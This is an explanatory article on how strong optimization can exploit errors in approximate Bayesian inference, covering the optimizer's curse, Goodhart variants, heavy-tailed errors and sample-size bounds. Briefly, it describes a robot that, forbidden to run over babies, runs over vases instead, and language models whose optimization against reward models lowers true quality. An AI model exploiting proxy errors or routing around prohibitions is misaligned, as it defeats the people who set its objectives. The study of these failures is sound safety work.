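# Can strong optimization exploit errors in approximate Bayesian inference?

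## What does exact Bayesian choice guarantee, and what changes when inference is approximate?

Bayesian decision theory describes how to choose under uncertainty. An agent starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each hypothesis, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each possible observation under each hypothesis. After an observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the products to sum to one. These new probabilities form the posterior. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the action's utilities under all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

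Except in small problems, nobody can do this averaging exactly, because there are too many hypotheses. A program can instead average over a random sample of hypotheses, replace the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions (variational inference), or use a neural network trained to output the answer directly (amortized inference). All of these methods give scores with some error. The error may not matter much for an agent that considers only one or a few actions. But a strong optimizer searches a huge number of actions for the highest score, and a score can be high because the action is good or because the error inflates it. When does such a search choose actions whose scores are high mainly because of error, and how much does the agent lose as a result?

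From here on, we assume that the prior and the likelihood are correct, so anything that still goes wrong is due to the computation. The effect of a wrong prior or likelihood is a separate question that people often confuse with this one.

### A small example

A planner has to decide whether to fell a wood beside a village, thin it or leave it alone. The planner does not know whether the villagers want timber (prior probability 0.5), want flood protection (0.3) or regard the wood as sacred (0.2). Then the village council lets a timber buyer survey the wood. The council would do this with probability 0.6 if the villagers want timber, 0.5 if they want flood protection, and 0.25 if they regard the wood as sacred. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, which rescale to posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

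| Action | Utility if timber (0.6) | Utility if flood protection (0.3) | Utility if sacred grove (0.1) | Exact value V(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 10 | 2 | −40 | 2.6 |
| Thin | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Leave | 0 | 6 | 10 | 2.8 |

The last column shows the exact value V(a), the expected utility of action a under the exact posterior. The best action, a*, has the highest V, so here the planner thins the wood.

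### Why the exact agent is not disappointed on average

The planner expects 5.5 from thinning and will get 6, 5 or 4. If the posterior is right, these outcomes average 5.5 when weighted by their probabilities. The average matches the expectation for an action fixed in advance, and also for one the agent picked because its expected value was the highest. The second case is less obvious, because picking the highest estimate usually favors estimates that are too high by chance, but the proof is short.

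Write D for the data, θ for the true hypothesis and U(a, θ) for the utility of action a if θ is true. Then V(a) = E[U(a, θ) | D]. The agent works out a* from D and from nothing else. So once D is given, a* is simply some fixed action, and

E[U(a*, θ) | D] = V(a*).

Averaging over all the data the agent might have seen gives E[U(a*, θ) − V(a*)] = 0. This argument doesn't depend on the number of actions, so it holds for an agent that searches 10¹⁰⁰ plans as well as for the planner with three. No other way of choosing from the same data can do better on average, because the action it picks has an exact value of at most V(a*). *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that explains the proof, uses this second point to argue against choosing the action with the highest raw estimate.

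The result comes from decision analysis, where *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) started from the complaint that recommended projects tend to turn out worse than analysts estimated. Even if the estimates are unbiased, so that their errors average zero, the option with the highest estimate will tend to be one whose error is positive, and this tendency is called the optimizer's curse. With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the highest estimate exceeds the option's true value by an average of 0.85 of the errors' standard deviation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same inflation for loops in which a language model system keeps whichever of several candidate changes measured best.

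Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the analysts' estimates as data. The decision maker puts a prior on the true values, describes how noisy the estimates are, uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior mean for each option, and ranks the options by these means. When prior and noise are both normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average, which Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, use in a more elaborate form for online experiments:

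posterior mean = [σ² / (σ² + τ)] · m + [τ / (σ² + τ)] · estimate,

where m and τ are the mean and variance of the prior and σ² is the variance of the noise. Noisy estimates shrink the most. Take m = 0 and τ = 4. An option with an estimate of 10 and a noise variance of 16 shrinks to 2, while an option with an estimate of 6 and a noise variance of 4 shrinks only to 3 and overtakes it. If all options are equally noisy and have the same prior, every estimate shrinks by the same rule and the ranking stays as it was. Only the expectations come down.

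Selection biases the raw estimate but not the posterior mean. An unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated draws of the noise, with the true values held fixed, but this no longer holds once the agent uses the estimates to choose. The posterior mean is right on average given the observed estimates, so choosing on the basis of those estimates doesn't bias it.

Luke Muehlhauser brought the idea to LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI alignment, in his post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). He argues that the head of a charity evaluator should be sceptical, to some degree, of a complex analysis that gives astronomical expected value to work on existential risk from AI, and should combine the analysis with a prior. He also adopts Smith and Winkler's definition of an option's "true" value as the expected value one would calculate with unlimited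 time, money and computing power. Their theory therefore applies to an agent that has a perfectly good model but too little computing power to use it, as well as to one with bad measurements.

### What the guarantee rests on

The proof assumes that the agent's probabilities match the distribution from which the true values are drawn. The blog post on the disappointed optimizer illustrates this assumption with a puzzle. With an extremely flat prior, posterior means are almost the same as raw estimates, so the Bayesian choice is almost the same as the choice that suffers from the curse, yet only the Bayesian choice is supposed to be free of disappointment. The puzzle arises because the agent chooses using its own expectation, while the outcome depends on the true distribution, and the proof treats the two as the same. If true values really are spread that widely, the options lie far apart and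 noise seldom changes which one wins. If they are not, the disappointment comes back because the flat prior is a wrong model. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, raises the same worry when he asks where the decision maker is supposed to get these distributions.

The guarantee also requires averaging over truths and data together. Mudd and Friedberg's group at Meta, which works on product experiments, separates two cases. If a company tests many different changes and wants to know the effect of those it launched, a Bayesian with a good prior needs no correction for selection. If it tests one change many times and looks only at the tests that came out well, a correction is needed, because the truth stays fixed while the data vary. The same distinction applies to the planner. Across many villages, thinning yields the expected 5.5 on average, but in villages where the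 grove is sacred, it always yields 4. The guarantee doesn't rule out this shortfall, and no agent with the same data could have ruled it out either.

Finally, the agent has to have the number V(a*) in hand. This is the assumption that approximate inference breaks.

### Inference error, overestimation and regret

Suppose the planner's program cannot average over the posterior and instead draws ten hypotheses from it at random. On average, one of the ten will be the sacred grove, but the probability that none will be is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Say the program draws timber seven times and flood protection three times. Its estimate V̂(a) of V(a) is then 7.6 for felling, 5.7 for thinning and 1.8 for leaving the wood alone, so the planner fells the wood.

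Write â for the chosen action, the one with the highest V̂. Three quantities describe what happened:

- The inference error of an action is e(a) = V̂(a) − V(a). It is +5.0 for felling, +0.2 for thinning and −1.0 for leaving.
- Overestimation is V̂(â) − V(â), the inference error of the chosen action. The planner expected 7.6 from an action worth 2.6, so it is 5.0.
- Regret is V(a*) − V(â), the exact value that the agent lost by choosing with the approximation. Here it is 5.5 − 2.6 = 2.9.

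(Usage varies. Ben-Haim, for one, says "regret" for what is here called overestimation.)

Half of the proof still works. The random draws give the planner no new information about the village, so the chosen action's average payoff is still V(â). But the planner sees the estimate V̂(â), which is too high on average because the planner picked the action with the highest estimate. As in the optimizer's curse, selection causes this error even though each action's estimate is unbiased, averaging exactly V(a) over all the samples the program could have drawn. The error arises even when the data and the model are correct.

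*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, warns that the literature measures this effect in more than one way. One measure subtracts the value of the truly best option from the winning estimate, and another subtracts the true value of the option that won. For the planner, the first is 7.6 − 5.5 = 2.1 and the second is 7.6 − 2.6 = 5.0. The difference, 2.9, is the regret. A study that reports only the first measure can therefore make an approximation look better than it is for an agent that receives the true value of the option it chose.

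How large can the regret get? Since V(a) = V̂(a) − e(a),

V(a*) − V(â) = [V̂(a*) − V̂(â)] + e(â) − e(a*).

The bracket is never positive, because â has the highest estimate. Therefore

regret ≤ e(â) − e(a*) ≤ 2 sup|e|,

where sup|e| is the largest size that the error reaches on any available action. In the example the middle quantity is 4.8 and the right-hand one is 10, against an actual regret of 2.9. The factor of two is needed in general. If two actions are worth 5.0 and 3.1, and the errors are −1 and +1, the estimates are 4.0 and 4.1, and the agent loses 1.9.

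The same inequality implies the optimizer's curse. Regret is never negative, so e(â) is at least e(a*). If the approximation is unbiased for the best action, the error for the chosen action is therefore at least zero on average.

A limit on sup|e| is a uniform error bound, since it holds for every available action at once. If no error exceeds 0.1 in size, the errors can cause a loss of at most 0.2, however hard an agent searches over any set of those actions. Imperfect inference therefore need not become fatal under enough optimization, though people often speak as if it must.

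A bound on the average error gives far less protection. For example, an agent might have a million actions with exact values between 0 and 10, and a program that estimates every value correctly except one, which it overestimates by 100. The average error is only 0.0001. An agent that picked at random would choose the overestimated action once in a million tries on average, but an optimizer would choose it every time. If there are N actions and the average size of the error is δ, the errors add up to Nδ, which is the best limit on regret that follows from δ alone. With a million actions and an average error of 0.0001, that limit is 100. Accuracy figures for approximate inference are very often averages over test cases or over draws from some distribution, and such an average by itself provides little information about the action that a search will pick.

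### Overestimation without harm

Overestimation can be large even when regret is zero. Suppose that the program adds 50 to the estimate of every action. The planner will still thin the wood, which was the right choice, so regret is zero, but the overestimation of 50 will leave the planner badly disappointed. In Smith and Winkler's example of three equally good options, the chosen option also looks better than it is, and regret is zero because no other option was better.

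Underestimating an option can also lead to a worse choice. If the program is exactly right about felling and leaving but estimates thinning at 2.7 when it is worth 5.5, the planner leaves the wood alone. It expects 2.8 and gets 2.8 on average, which is 2.7 less than thinning would have given. An agent that checks only whether its choices live up to their estimates would never find this mistake.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a stand-in, V̂, for a goal, V, causes the statistical relationship between the two to collapse. Two of their four variants matter for inference error. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high V̂ also selects for a large gap between V̂ and V, as in the optimizer's curse. In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches extreme values of V̂, where the usual relationship between V̂ and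 V no longer holds.

It seems better to reserve the name "Goodhart failure" for cases with a real loss of value, where optimization keeps raising the estimate while the exact value gains little or falls. The constant 50 does not qualify, and regressional Goodhart often doesn't either. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the proxy is the goal plus normal noise, and stronger selection still raises the goal, though by less than it raises the proxy. The case of the planner who fells the wood qualifies because the error made the planner miss a better action that was available.

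### The dispute between Armstrong and Demski

In 2019, two alignment researchers debated whether Bayesian reasoning protects against Goodhart's law. Stuart Armstrong began the exchange with *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), which imagines a robot crossing a grid to reach a flag. Told not to run over babies, the robot runs over vases, which people also value. Forbidding vases too would only shift the problem to another object. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the baby as one example of things that matter, and learn from similar examples that people care about, say, one object in six. It then takes a more careful route. If people keep raising their own estimate, from one in twelve to one in nine to one in six, the robot can notice the pattern and adopt one in three before they do. Armstrong concludes that if the uncertainty is fully accounted for,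 "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski disagreed, withdrawing an earlier claim of his own. His first argument is an intuition that if a roughly right utility function is unsafe to optimize hard, so is a weighted mixture of many such functions, because the mixture is also only roughly right. It may withstand more optimization before it fails, but that is a difference of degree.

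Demski also argues that the proof of no disappointment assumes an objectively correct prior, which real agents don't have. A common fallback is to assume realizability, meaning that at least one hypothesis in the agent's set is true. Demski doubts this too, because the world is much larger than any agent inside it. Even with realizability, he argues, a true utility function with less than half of the weight may get no consideration, because the optimizer can sacrifice it to score higher on the others. A commenter under the post, apparently Armstrong, agrees that realizability is needed but rejects the one-half threshold. The commenter argues that the threshold holds only if utility is roughly linear in resources, and that if people's real values include steep losses when some key thing disappears, even a small weight will protect that thing.

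The points about wrong priors and missing hypotheses no longer apply once the prior is correct. Demski agrees that if the true utility function is drawn from the agent's distribution, maximizing expected utility is the best strategy and every kind of Goodhart problem disappears.

The point about weights still holds, but its meaning changes. Suppose that in the village example, felling a sacred grove has a value of −10 instead of −40. The exact expected value of felling is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 5.6, so the planner with exact inference fells the wood and accepts a one-in-ten chance of destroying the grove. This gamble is taken at the correct odds and has the value the planner computed, so no proxy has diverged from its goal. Someone who finds it reckless must object either to expected utility or to the value of −10. By contrast, a planner who fells the wood because a sample of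 ten happened to contain no sacred grove is acting on the wrong odds.

The remaining dispute is over Demski's first intuition, applied to V̂ instead of the mixture. When the prior is correct, the exact posterior expectation is not a proxy for anything, but the computed expectation is a proxy for the exact one. *AISC team report* (2023), from a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes this step explicit. The group proves that the exact Bayesian objective remains valid when maximized, then argues that an agent will not have that objective because priors are hard to specify and the distribution may be too hard to compute. An agent that maximizes an approximation of it is again maximizing a proxy, which the group calls a second-level Goodhart's law.

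In this narrower setting, Armstrong's claim holds for an agent that accounts for its uncertainty exactly, but is not guaranteed for one that does so only approximately. Demski's intuition that a nearly right objective must fail under enough optimization pressure is too strong, because a uniform error bound limits the loss under any amount of pressure. Whether strong optimization causes a large loss depends on how large e(a) becomes on the actions a search can reach, and on whether the search tends to find actions where e(a) is large. Both depend on the particular approximation, so general arguments about Bayes and Goodhart do not settle them.

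One reply is that the agent should also be uncertain about its own computation and apply Bayes' rule to that uncertainty. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post had already objected, in effect, that adjusted estimates are just new estimates with the same problem. The camp's team mostly agrees. It argues that the agent's approximate posterior already reflects its best attempt to use what it knows, so if another layer of reasoning improves the result, the agent must have done the first layer badly. The team offers this as an intuition, and it is open to doubt. An agent may well do the first layer badly because it lacks computing power. A correction that needs little computation and removes most of the inflation from the highest estimates would then be worth having, even if it is also approximate.

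## How does searching more actions turn inference error into overestimated value?

Suppose an agent compares n actions that are equally valuable under exact inference, and its inference errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. No choice can cause regret, but the agent overestimates the value of the action it picks by the largest of the n errors. On average, this overestimate rises from 0.85σ for three actions to about 2σ for 30, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It is 4.86σ for a million actions and about 7.1σ for a trillion.

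The largest error grows slowly because large normal errors are rare. The probability that an error exceeds tσ falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so among n actions about n·e^(−t²/2) errors are that large. This number drops to about one when t = √(2 ln n), so the largest error grows like σ√(2 ln n). For realistic searches, the formula slightly overestimates the largest error, giving 5.26σ for a million actions.

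If the actions differ in exact value, errors have less influence on which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler simulated three actions with equally spaced exact values, but a mistake in the simulation made the overestimation look much too small. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the correct figures. Gaps and overestimations below are in units of the error's standard deviation.

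| Gap between exact values | Probability of choosing the best action | Overestimation, first published | Overestimation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With a gap of 1, the agent picks a worse action 27% of the time. It loses one or two standard deviations with each mistake, so its average regret is between 0.27 and 0.54.

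### With normal errors, more search still finds better actions

Now suppose the exact values of a million actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors are independent of them and normal with σ = 0.5. The estimates then have variance 1.25 and standard deviation 1.118, so the highest estimate averages 4.86 × 1.118, or about 5.4. On average, an action's exact value is 1/1.25 = 80% of its estimate (the same weighting as in the Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse). The chosen action is therefore worth about 4.35, compared with about 4.86 for the best of the million.

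| Actions searched | Estimate of chosen action | Its exact value | Exact value of best action | Overestimation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 3.24 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 4.86 | 1.09 | 0.51 |
| 10¹² | 8.0 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Overestimation and regret both grow with the search, but so does the value the agent gets. It always gets 1/√(1 + σ²) of the best action's value, which is 89% here. Even if σ were 3, so that most of the variation in the estimates was error, a search over a million actions would find one with an estimated value of 15.4 and a true value of 1.54, and a larger search would find a better one. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that picking the highest proxy is the best strategy in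 this normal case.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same case by measuring the correlation between proxy and goal among only the highest-scoring options. They prove that this correlation falls to zero, though very slowly, as selection gets stronger. In the example above, the correlation between V̂ and V is 0.89 over all actions but only about 0.4 within the top millionth. The estimate is a poor guide to which of these top actions is better, but nearly all of them are very good, so the low correlation does not indicate a Goodhart failure.

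### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Among normal errors above four standard deviations, fewer than 1% are above five. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) uses this fact to explain why search works in the normal case. Extreme true values and extreme errors are both so rare that an action with a very high estimate most likely has a fairly high true value and a fairly large error. With heavy-tailed errors, the higher the threshold, the larger the share of errors above it that exceed it by at least one unit. An action with a very high estimate then most likely has an ordinary true value and an enormous error.

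The table below shows the results of searching a million actions whose exact values follow the same normal distribution as before. The error has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 in every row, and only the shape of its distribution differs.

| Shape of the error | Median estimate of chosen action | Its average exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.4 | 4.35 |
| Exponential | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | 34 | 0.1 |

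The Student t distribution is a standard model for data with outliers. With three degrees of freedom, doubling a large error makes it only about eight times rarer. Among a million actions, about 210 then have errors above 5, which is more than the exact value of the best action. The agent almost always picks one of these 210, and its choice is barely better than a random action. With only a hundred actions, the chance that any error exceeds 5 is about 2%, and the agent gets an action worth roughly 2. The larger search therefore does much worse, even though both searches use the same approximation with the same average error.

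El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this reversal for a goal distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, with an error that follows a power law. As selection gets stronger, the average goal first rises, then drops sharply, and finally returns to its level without selection. They explain that an action worth g needs an error of at least m − g to reach a high estimate m. Power-law errors that exceed a threshold do so by an average amount proportional to the threshold. Worse actions need larger errors to reach m, so they overshoot it by more on average and tend to rank above better actions among the highest estimates.

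The same paper gives a rough rule for when to stop. If ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal, selecting a fraction of options smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, an agent could narrow its options only to the top 49%, and with 0.99, only to the top 14%. Selecting from the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds come from the case where the goal is bounded and the error has a power-law tail. In another of the paper's examples, the goal also has a power-law tail, and the harm begins only when selection reaches about one option in four million, while the rule would put it at one in 256.

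Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result. They model optimization as keeping only the actions with V̂ ≥ t and then raising t. In the notation used here, they assume that:

- V and e are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential. For two independent errors e₁ and e₂, the ratio P(e₁ + e₂ > x) / P(e₁ > x) approaches 2 as x grows. In other words, when the sum of two errors is very large, this is almost always because one of them is.
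- V has a lighter tail than e by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, the quantity tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(e > t) approaches zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, E[V | V̂ ≥ t] approaches E[V]. In the limit, choosing by the estimate gains nothing over picking at random.

In the proof, keeping only actions with V̂ ≥ t multiplies the probability of each possible exact value v by P(e > t − v) and then rescales. When t is large and the tail of e is heavy, this factor is almost the same for every ordinary v, so selection barely changes the relative proportions of ordinary values. Unusually high values are too rare among the selected actions to raise the average much, because an exact value near t is much rarer than an error near t, and a moderately high value together with a moderately large error is rarer than one huge error.

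Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. If V and e are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) approaches zero, then E[V | V̂ ≥ t] grows without limit. Normal errors and bounded errors satisfy the last condition. For exponential errors the ratio stays constant, so the value in the table stops rising at 2.0 however many more actions the agent searches. If the error is heavy-tailed but exact values have a sufficiently heavier tail, the first theorem applies with V and e swapped, and strong selection finds actions whose exact value is high.

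No real agent reaches the limit in these theorems. If every utility lies between 0 and 10, and the program estimates V(a) by averaging them, no error can exceed 10. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded error as effectively heavy-tailed if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" may suggest more harm than the theorem shows. If e is independent of V, selection cannot make the average value lower than random choice would, because for any given e, the condition V + e ≥ t only sets a minimum for V.

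### When the size of the error depends on the action

The assumption that inference error is independent of an action's exact value is hard to defend, because the same features of an action often affect both its exact value and how hard that value is to compute. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* itself notes that more complicated plans probably have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate. The dependence can also help, since an excellent plan that comes with a formal proof may be easy to check.

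A critical review under the post calls the independence assumption implausible for most applications, because a proxy usually works well in ordinary situations and breaks down in unfamiliar ones. The reviewer's example is smiling faces, which indicate happiness until the world contains many more artificial faces than people. In that example the objective itself is wrong, but a network that learns to approximate posterior values from ordinary actions can break down in the same way on strange ones, even if the model behind it is correct. The reviewer suggests studying an optimizer that learns an approximation of its objective and then maximizes the approximation.

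Without independence, light tails no longer guarantee a gain. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, exact values are standard normal, and the error has mean zero and standard deviation 2 for actions worth between −1 and 1. All other actions have no error at all. A search over a million actions finds one that looks like almost 10 and is worth less than 1, and it passes over the best action, whose value of 4.86 the program knows exactly. (The paper gives the limit of the value under ever stronger selection as 0. It should be 1, because a normal error still favors the better actions within the noisy range. In both cases the gain stops.)

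El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome can also be far worse than random choice. In their construction, the error has zero mean and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail gets heavier as the goal's value falls. Stronger selection then lowers the goal's average value without limit. Checking the error's mean and variance separately for good and bad actions would not reveal the problem.

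Yudkowsky's example in the Arbital article uses only ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent estimates their values with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased and normally distributed. The highest estimate among the five good actions will be about $12, and there is about a 90% chance that at least one bad action has a higher estimate. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore gets about −$17 on average, compared with −$5 for picking at random.

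The agent's loss depends heavily on which actions have the larger errors. If we swap the errors, so that their standard deviation is $100 for the good actions and $2 for the bad ones, the agent picks a good action about 99% of the time. It overestimates the value of its choice by about $116, more than before, but loses almost nothing as a result.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post drew random numbers for a milder case. One box is labeled 50 and contains exactly 50 gold coins. Nine others contain 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Five of these nine labels came out above 50, the highest at 60. Someone who goes by the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins. Knowing how noisy each label is would be enough to avoid this, and it would also help in Yudkowsky's example.

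Language models provide some evidence about tails and dependence, but in a setting where the objective itself is wrong. Developers train them against reward models, which predict how people would rate a response. Kwa and colleagues used a reward model to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat and found that the scores were approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed error. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and value explains the discrepancy, though they acknowledge that the reward models in the earlier study may have had heavier tails.

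### Correlated errors

A search has the most chances to find a large error when the errors are independent. A component shared by all the errors moves every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose every pair of errors has correlation r. Each error then consists of a shared part and an individual part with standard deviation σ√(1 − r), and only the individual parts affect which action the search chooses. With r = 0.9 and a million equally good actions, the average overestimation is 4.86σ × √0.1 = 1.54σ. Ten actions with independent errors would give the same average, so the effective number of actions by this measure is ten.

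In practice, only similar actions may share similar errors. If a million plans consist of a thousand families, and the thousand variants in each family have the same error, the effective number of plans is 1,000 and the overestimation is 3.24σ. For the same reason, an agent with infinitely many possible actions need not encounter infinitely large errors. For instance, an action might have d settings between 0 and 1, with an error that changes substantially only when some setting moves by 0.1. There are then roughly 10ᵈ separate chances for a large error, and the formula σ√(2 ln n) gives about 2.1σ√d. This is 6.8σ for ten settings and 68σ for a thousand, if the errors remain normally distributed that far into the tail.

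Correlation between exact values increases overestimation, because it brings the actions' values closer together and so gives the errors more influence over which action is chosen. In the normal example with a million actions and σ = 0.5, a correlation of 0.9 raises the overestimation from 1.09 to 2.06 and the regret from 0.51 to 0.72.

Arbital's article lists four things that can make a search over many policies reliable: very precise estimates, a best option whose lead is larger than the uncertainty, a good prior together with knowledge of how noisy each estimate is, or noise that is mostly correlated across policies. A program can produce some correlation by using the same random hypotheses to evaluate every action, but this doesn't make the errors equal. When the village planner's ten draws all missed the sacred grove, they raised the estimate for felling by 5.0 and lowered the estimate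 for leaving the wood alone by 1.0.

### Gradient search

An agent that uses gradient ascent can select on error without comparing a list of actions. It starts with one action and repeatedly changes it in the direction that increases V̂ fastest. The slope of V̂ is the slope of V plus the slope of e, so each change favors higher error as well as higher value.

Take actions described by d numbers, with exact value

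V(a) = −½(a₁² + … + a_d²).

The best action has every number at zero and is worth 0. Let the error be

e(a) = g₁a₁ + … + g_d a_d,

where each slope gᵢ is a random normal number with standard deviation 0.1. Even an agent that starts at the best action moves away from it, because V is flat there and e is not. It stops at a = g, where the two slopes cancel. The overestimation at that point is g₁² + … + g_d², or about 0.01d, and the regret is half as much. With ten dimensions the agent loses only 0.05, but with 10,000 it loses about 50. In the latter case, a random action equally far from the start would typically have an error of about 1, while the chosen action has an error of about 100. The search has combined 10,000 small errors that would mostly cancel in a random direction.

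Gradient ascent can also get stuck on the first peak it reaches, so it covers fewer actions than a full search would. It may then miss larger errors elsewhere, but also better actions.

### Which properties of the error matter

To predict how a search will turn out, designers need to know how large the errors are compared with the differences in exact value, and how heavy-tailed they are. They also need to know how strongly errors are correlated across actions, and whether the largest ones fall on actions with low exact value. If they can compute exact values for a random sample of actions, they can measure the typical error size and how strongly errors on similar actions are correlated.

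Rare, large errors are harder to measure. If a test of 30,000 random actions finds no error above 5, such errors could still affect as many as one action in 10,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit). A search over a million actions could then include up to about a hundred of them. A random sample also contains few of the bad actions with very high estimates, which matter most. To find those, designers have to run the search and recompute the estimates for its top choices with a slower, more accurate method. This check will still miss good actions whose estimates were too low.

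## How many posterior samples does a large search need?

With one kind of approximation, an agent can make its inference errors smaller simply by computing for longer. It draws N hypotheses θ₁, …, θ_N at random from the posterior and averages each action's utility over them:

V̂(a) = [U(a, θ₁) + … + U(a, θ_N)] / N.

It then chooses the action with the highest average, as the village planner did with N = 10. Operations researchers call this procedure sample average approximation. In *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation*, Khalid and Sturt (2025) apply it to a firm deciding which products to offer. They simulate customers from a model of demand, then look for the selection that would earn the most from those customers. The procedure works with almost any distribution a computer can sample from.

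The planner's sample of seven timber hypotheses and three flood hypotheses was unlucky. Averaged over all the samples the program could have drawn, the results are as follows. (Thinning, the best action, has an exact value of 5.5.)

| Hypotheses drawn | Probability of felling the wood | Average estimate of chosen action | Its average exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 32% | 6.1 | 4.5 |
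| 100 | 1% | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The highest average is too high in expectation for any N, although with 100 hypotheses the excess is tiny. In every sample, the highest average is at least as high as the average for a*, and the average for a* is right in expectation. Formally, this is a case of Jensen's inequality, because taking a maximum is a convex operation:

E[max V̂(a)] ≥ max E[V̂(a)] = V(a*).

*Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (Dentcheva and Lin, 2021) gives the same argument for costs, where the lowest average is too low. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) credits the observation to a 1999 paper by Mak, Morton and Wood.

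This bias never grows as N increases. Suppose the agent has drawn N + 1 hypotheses. Leaving out each one in turn gives N + 1 smaller samples, and an action's average over the full sample is the mean of its averages over the smaller ones. The action with the highest average over the full sample may not have the highest average over every smaller one, so the highest average over N + 1 hypotheses is at most the mean of the highest averages over N. However, the bias can shrink slowly. Dentcheva and Lin found in numerical experiments that it could still be significant with large samples.

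Searching over many actions makes the bias much worse. Suppose that each of a million actions has utility +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, so that every exact value is 0. With N = 100, the action with the highest average will typically seem worth about 0.48, because it happened to have utility +1 under 74 of the 100 hypotheses. If the agent evaluates this action on 100 new hypotheses, the average will be close to 0, give or take 0.1. If the original sample had contained 10,000 hypotheses, the best action would have seemed worth only about 0.05.

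### A guarantee for every action at once

How large must N be to make every estimate accurate? Take a single action whose utility always lies within a range of width R. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of N independent draws is off by more than ε:

P(|V̂(a) − V(a)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²/R²).

The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). For a set of |A| actions, the probability that any estimate is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2|A| exp(−2Nε²/R²). To keep this below δ, it is enough to draw

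N ≥ (R²/2ε²) · ln(2|A|/δ)

hypotheses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent then has a uniform error bound of ε, and its regret is at most 2ε.

The required sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. The table gives the sample sizes for R = 1 and ε = δ = 0.01, which limit regret to 2% of the utility range with 99% probability.

| Available actions | Hypotheses needed |
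|---|---|
| 1 | 26,500 |
| 10⁶ | 95,600 |
| 10¹² | 165,000 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1.2 million |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 3.5 million |

Naming one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ actions takes 1,000 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of actions but requires only about 3,500 more hypotheses, so the number of hypotheses needed grows in proportion to the length of an action's description. The guarantee also covers actions that the search never visits, which matters because no computer could evaluate 2¹⁰⁰⁰ actions one by one. The agent can use the same hypotheses to evaluate every action, because the errors don't have to be independent across actions.

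The number of samples needed must grow at least logarithmically with |A|. If the agent tests the million worthless actions above on only ten hypotheses, about 1,000 of them will have utility +1 on all ten, and the agent could not use the sample to distinguish them from excellent actions. Blum and Hardt (2015) prove a general result of this kind in *The Ladder*, a paper about scoring machine learning competitions. For k candidates fixed in advance, no method using only n samples can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log k / n) in its estimate of the best score.

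The formula can require far more samples than a particular problem needs. In the village example, the planner is sure to thin the wood if every error is below 1.35, half the gap between the two best actions. Utilities range from −40 to 10, so R = 50, and the formula requires about 4,400 hypotheses for 99% confidence, but 100 are nearly enough. The formula requires more because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the utilities and must hold for the worst distribution within it.

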